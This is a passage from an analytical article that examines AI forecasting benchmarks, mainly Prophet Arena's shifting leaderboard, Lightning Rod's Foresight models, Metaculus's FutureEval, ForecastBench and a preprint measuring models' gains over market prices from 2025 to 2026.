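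The larger swings matter because a realistic average gain is small. They would matter less if the average gain were also large, as it is when a model disagrees strongly with the market and is right. By the same kind of calculation, detecting an average profit of 5 cents per dollar would take about 2,500 independent bets at a price of 50 cents, and about 20,000 at 11 cents, the price of the Toronto contract.

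## How the rankings moved and what they show about progress

Prophet Arena's leaderboard changes whenever events resolve or new models join, so each ranking holds only for its date. According to reports at the launch in August 2025, GPT-5 led on accuracy with 82.21% and o3-mini led on returns. The accuracy figure is apparently one minus the Brier score, which would make GPT-5's Brier score 0.178. GPT-5 was still the most accurate model on 10 September, with a Brier score of 0.179 over 816 events, and on 11 October, with 0.184 over 1,367 events. By October, o3-mini had dropped to 12th on returns.

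GPT-5's scores got slightly worse over two months, presumably because the set of events changed and not because the model did. The August score is also the least reliable of the three, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 only that month and few of its forecasts could have resolved.

Chance alone could explain o3-mini's fall. A few winning bets on long shots can decide a ranking by returns, and o3-mini's margin of error in October included the average returns of every model ranked from 6th to 23rd.

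### The 551 events added after September

The September and October snapshots allow a rough estimate of how the models did on the events in between. Yang and colleagues give scores for five models and the market baseline at both dates. If the 816 earlier events all belong to the later 1,367, the remaining 551 must account for the change. For GPT-5, that gives

$$\frac{1367 \times 0.184 - 816 \times 0.179}{551} \approx 0.191 .$$

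| Forecaster | 816 events (10 September) | 1,367 events (11 October) | Implied for the 551 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Grok-4 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Market baseline | 0.188 | 0.187 | 0.186 |

GPT-5 went from leading the market by 0.009 to trailing it by about 0.006 on the added events, where all five models trailed. The published scores have only three decimal places, so each implied score could be off by 0.002. GPT-5 would still trail by about 0.002 if the rounding favoured it as much as possible.

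A bigger uncertainty is that the last column may mix new events with new forecasts on old events. The September figures use only forecasts submitted by 10 September, while the October cut-off applies to the date an event resolved. An event still open on 10 September could therefore be in the September set with its early forecasts and in the October set with both its early and later forecasts.

The September lead of 0.009 would have looked convincing at the time. Both scores had margins of error of 0.008, so the lead was statistically significant if the correlation between the two forecasters' scores was above about 0.4, and that correlation was probably much higher. A month later the lead had fallen to 0.003. The margins of error account for chance in which events came up, but not for a change in the kind of event.

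Such a change probably did happen. Llama 4 Scout's implied score improved by 0.027 while GPT-5's worsened by 0.012, and the market's barely moved. Meta released Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, in April 2025, and nothing suggests that it changed in September. Its improvement also exceeds the roughly 0.017 that chance could easily produce. Something about the later events, or the news and prices that came with them, brought the models' scores closer together. The gap between the best and worst of the five shrank from 0.051 to 0.011, although their order stayed the same.

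The share of sports events is one possible explanation for the change in GPT-5's lead over the market. In the September data, the lead grew as the share of sport fell, from 0.009 on all 816 events to 0.018 on a subset of 250 that was half sport and 0.021 on the balanced set of 152. The American football season starts in September, so the added events may have contained more sport than the earlier ones, which would have reduced GPT-5's lead without any change in the model.

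### New models on the 2026 leaderboard

Xu's group has kept working on the benchmark. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* appeared in July 2026, and *ForecastGym*, a November 2026 paper on a different forecasting benchmark, cites a Prophet Arena "Time-Gated Search Benchmark" from the same year. In the July paper, Gu and colleagues write that every agent on the AI leaderboard loses money, although several beat the market on accuracy. They cite the 2025 paper for this, but GPT-5 High was the only entry in that paper with a better published score than the market's.

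The dated rankings from 2026 come from Lightning Rod, a company that sells forecasting models, and its own models top them. Lightning Rod reports that in February its 32-billion-parameter model, Foresight-32B, ranked first in sports, with a "Market Return" of 105.9%. In March a successor, Foresight V3, ranked first overall by Brier score and also led in sports. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* puts Gemini 3 Pro second and GPT-5.2 third. The company's announcement also lists Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 among the models that Foresight V3 beat.

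Foresight V3 is much smaller than these rivals, and Lightning Rod attributes its lead to training on forecasting itself. The process works in four steps:

1. One program reads a dated news article and writes a question about what might happen next, using only what was known on that date. An article from January 2025 about Capital One's planned purchase of Discover, for example, could produce a question about whether regulators would approve it by 31 March.
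2. A second program searches later articles for the answer.
3. The model makes several separate attempts at the question, each ending in a probability.
4. A proper scoring rule grades each attempt against the outcome, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the better scores.

The method rewards the same thing as the leaderboard's accuracy measure, while general-purpose models mostly train for other tasks. This could plausibly help, and Prophet Arena is a reasonable place to test it because every model gets the same packet, so a vendor can't gain an edge through better search.

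But a first-place ranking reveals little about the size of the lead. Lightning Rod's text gives the order of the models but not their overall Brier scores, the number of events those scores cover or the market's position. In October 2025, the Brier scores of the five most accurate models and settings were within 0.005 of each other. If the scores were as close in March 2026, a few surprising results could have changed the order. Companies are also more likely to announce a snapshot in which they came first. Lightning Rod itself reports that Gemini was marginally ahead of Foresight V3 on ForecastBench in July 2026.

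If the 105.9% return is defined as in the 2025 paper, where every entry lost money, it means a profit of 5.9 cents per dollar bet. But it covers only one subject and is the best result among many entries, which makes it more likely that luck played a part. Lightning Rod gives 2,041 events for the sports ranking, a modest number for confirming a profit of that size.

The leading models stayed the same between August and October 2025, but the events they forecast changed. By March 2026 both had changed, so the later ranking can't show how much better Foresight V3 is than the GPT-5 of October 2025. That comparison would require old and new models to forecast the same events. Gu and colleagues tested three models from the 2025 results alongside newer ones, but all three were in the bottom six for accuracy in October 2025, so beating them doesn't show progress over the best models of that year.

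### What the project has claimed about the pace

Yang and colleagues describe what models could do in 2025 but make no claims about how fast they were improving. In the abstract, they credit many models with "impressive forecasting capabilities", and in the introduction they give the rapid progress of AI as a reason to test forecasting. Their main text and results tables contain no rate of improvement and no date by which models should overtake the market. They write that their main aim is to find out which abilities make a model a good forecaster, and that ranking models is secondary.

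Yang and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on better reasoning, because the models' written explanations differed more in how well they combined evidence than in how well they extracted it. This is a hypothesis, and it comes from comparing different models at one time.

The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5 High in the October results. GPT-4o scored 0.198, and GPT-5 High, which came out 15 months later, scored 0.184. Their margins of error don't overlap, so the newer model was very probably the better forecaster on these events. Dividing the 0.014 gap by 15 months would give an improvement of about 0.011 a year.

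That rate depends on which models are compared. Llama 4 Scout came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 0.219, so the same method applied to that pair would show forecasting getting worse by about 0.023 a year. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, and R1's score was 0.102 worse than V3's. The models also differ in maker, size and how much they reason before answering. GPT-5 scored 0.188 at its minimal reasoning setting, so the reasoning setting alone accounts for more than a quarter of its gap with GPT-4o.

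The scores of OpenAI's larger models fit steady progress better. GPT-4.1 and o3, both from April 2025, scored 0.192 and 0.188, between GPT-4o and GPT-5 High. But these four models were picked with the results already known, and o4-mini, also from April 2025, scored 0.196. All of these models saw the market price when forecasting, which narrows the differences between their scores. If the price was already close to the true probability, even a much better model could score only slightly better.

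Comparing each generation of models with the market at the time avoids some of these problems. GPT-5 High led the market by 0.003 in October 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol led it by 0.0033 in Gu and colleagues' tests the next year. By this crude measure, the models made almost no progress, but the later tests used other events, another prompt and a second exchange, and the market may have improved as well.

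### Trackers that follow change over time

Two other projects are better suited to measuring progress because they compare AI forecasters with skilled people repeatedly. One is FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Developers enter bots, which usually combine a language model with their own search and instructions, and Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of its professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

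| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Nearly all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The bots were losing ground before that period, and the change since spring 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The series has no reading between those two dates, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once. The series also doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of better software around them, and the questions differ from season to season.

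The result made recent summaries out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus analyses up to May 2026, reported that the professionals had won every quarterly comparison by a large margin. By September, Metaculus had titled its spring analysis *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

Also, only the best bots are near parity with the professionals. A team Wilson formed from all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026, about as badly as the top ten bots had done two years earlier. In the individual ranking, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

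On ForecastBench, the other tracker, the best model in October 2025 was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable. Noise could still be hiding a small gap. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. He also works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

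These results concern a different kind of forecaster from those in Prophet Arena. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the AI systems matching top humans are usually specialised ones from forecasting companies, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Prophet Arena gives every model a fixed packet and no tools of its own, so its main ranking doesn't reflect improvements in search or the software around the models.

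### Progress against people and progress against prices

*Beyond Brier*, a preprint that Vaticinus Research published in June 2026, is the most direct challenge to the idea of rapid progress. It uses 370,972 resolved forecasts on market questions from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models range from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series.

Its measure is how much a model's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price:

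$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ln P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{price and model}) - \ln P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{price})\right] .$$

A model that copies the price exactly gets a respectable Brier score but adds zero on this measure. The average gain was about 0.001 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the price alone gave 60% to what eventually happened, a gain of that size would raise the figure to about 60.06%. The gain did not grow with newer models, and the trend was −0.004 nats a year (95% interval −0.008 to −0.002). In the one round with published human forecasts, people did about ten times better, though a single round is weak evidence.

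This is compatible with the parity findings. A model can close the gap with skilled people by following market prices more closely or by improving on questions that have no market, and neither would raise the gain in *Beyond Brier*. A flat or falling trend also doesn't prove that the models stopped improving. If traders increasingly use language models, prices will already contain much of what a new model could add.

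GPT-5.6 Sol's lead of 0.0033 over the price is harder to square with *Beyond Brier*. For a well-calibrated forecaster near 50%, a Brier advantage of that size corresponds to about

$$\frac{0.0033}{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.0066 \text{ nats},$$

or more than six times the preprint's average. Part of the difference could come from the choice of models, since GPT-5.6 Sol was among the best of the 18 that Gu and colleagues tested and the 0.001 is typical of hundreds of configurations. Part could come from the markets. *Beyond Brier* measures gains over liquid prices, while a thinly traded contract on Kalshi leaves more errors to correct. The two estimates may not even conflict, because the interval around GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage goes down to 0.0003, which would be only about 0.0006 nats.
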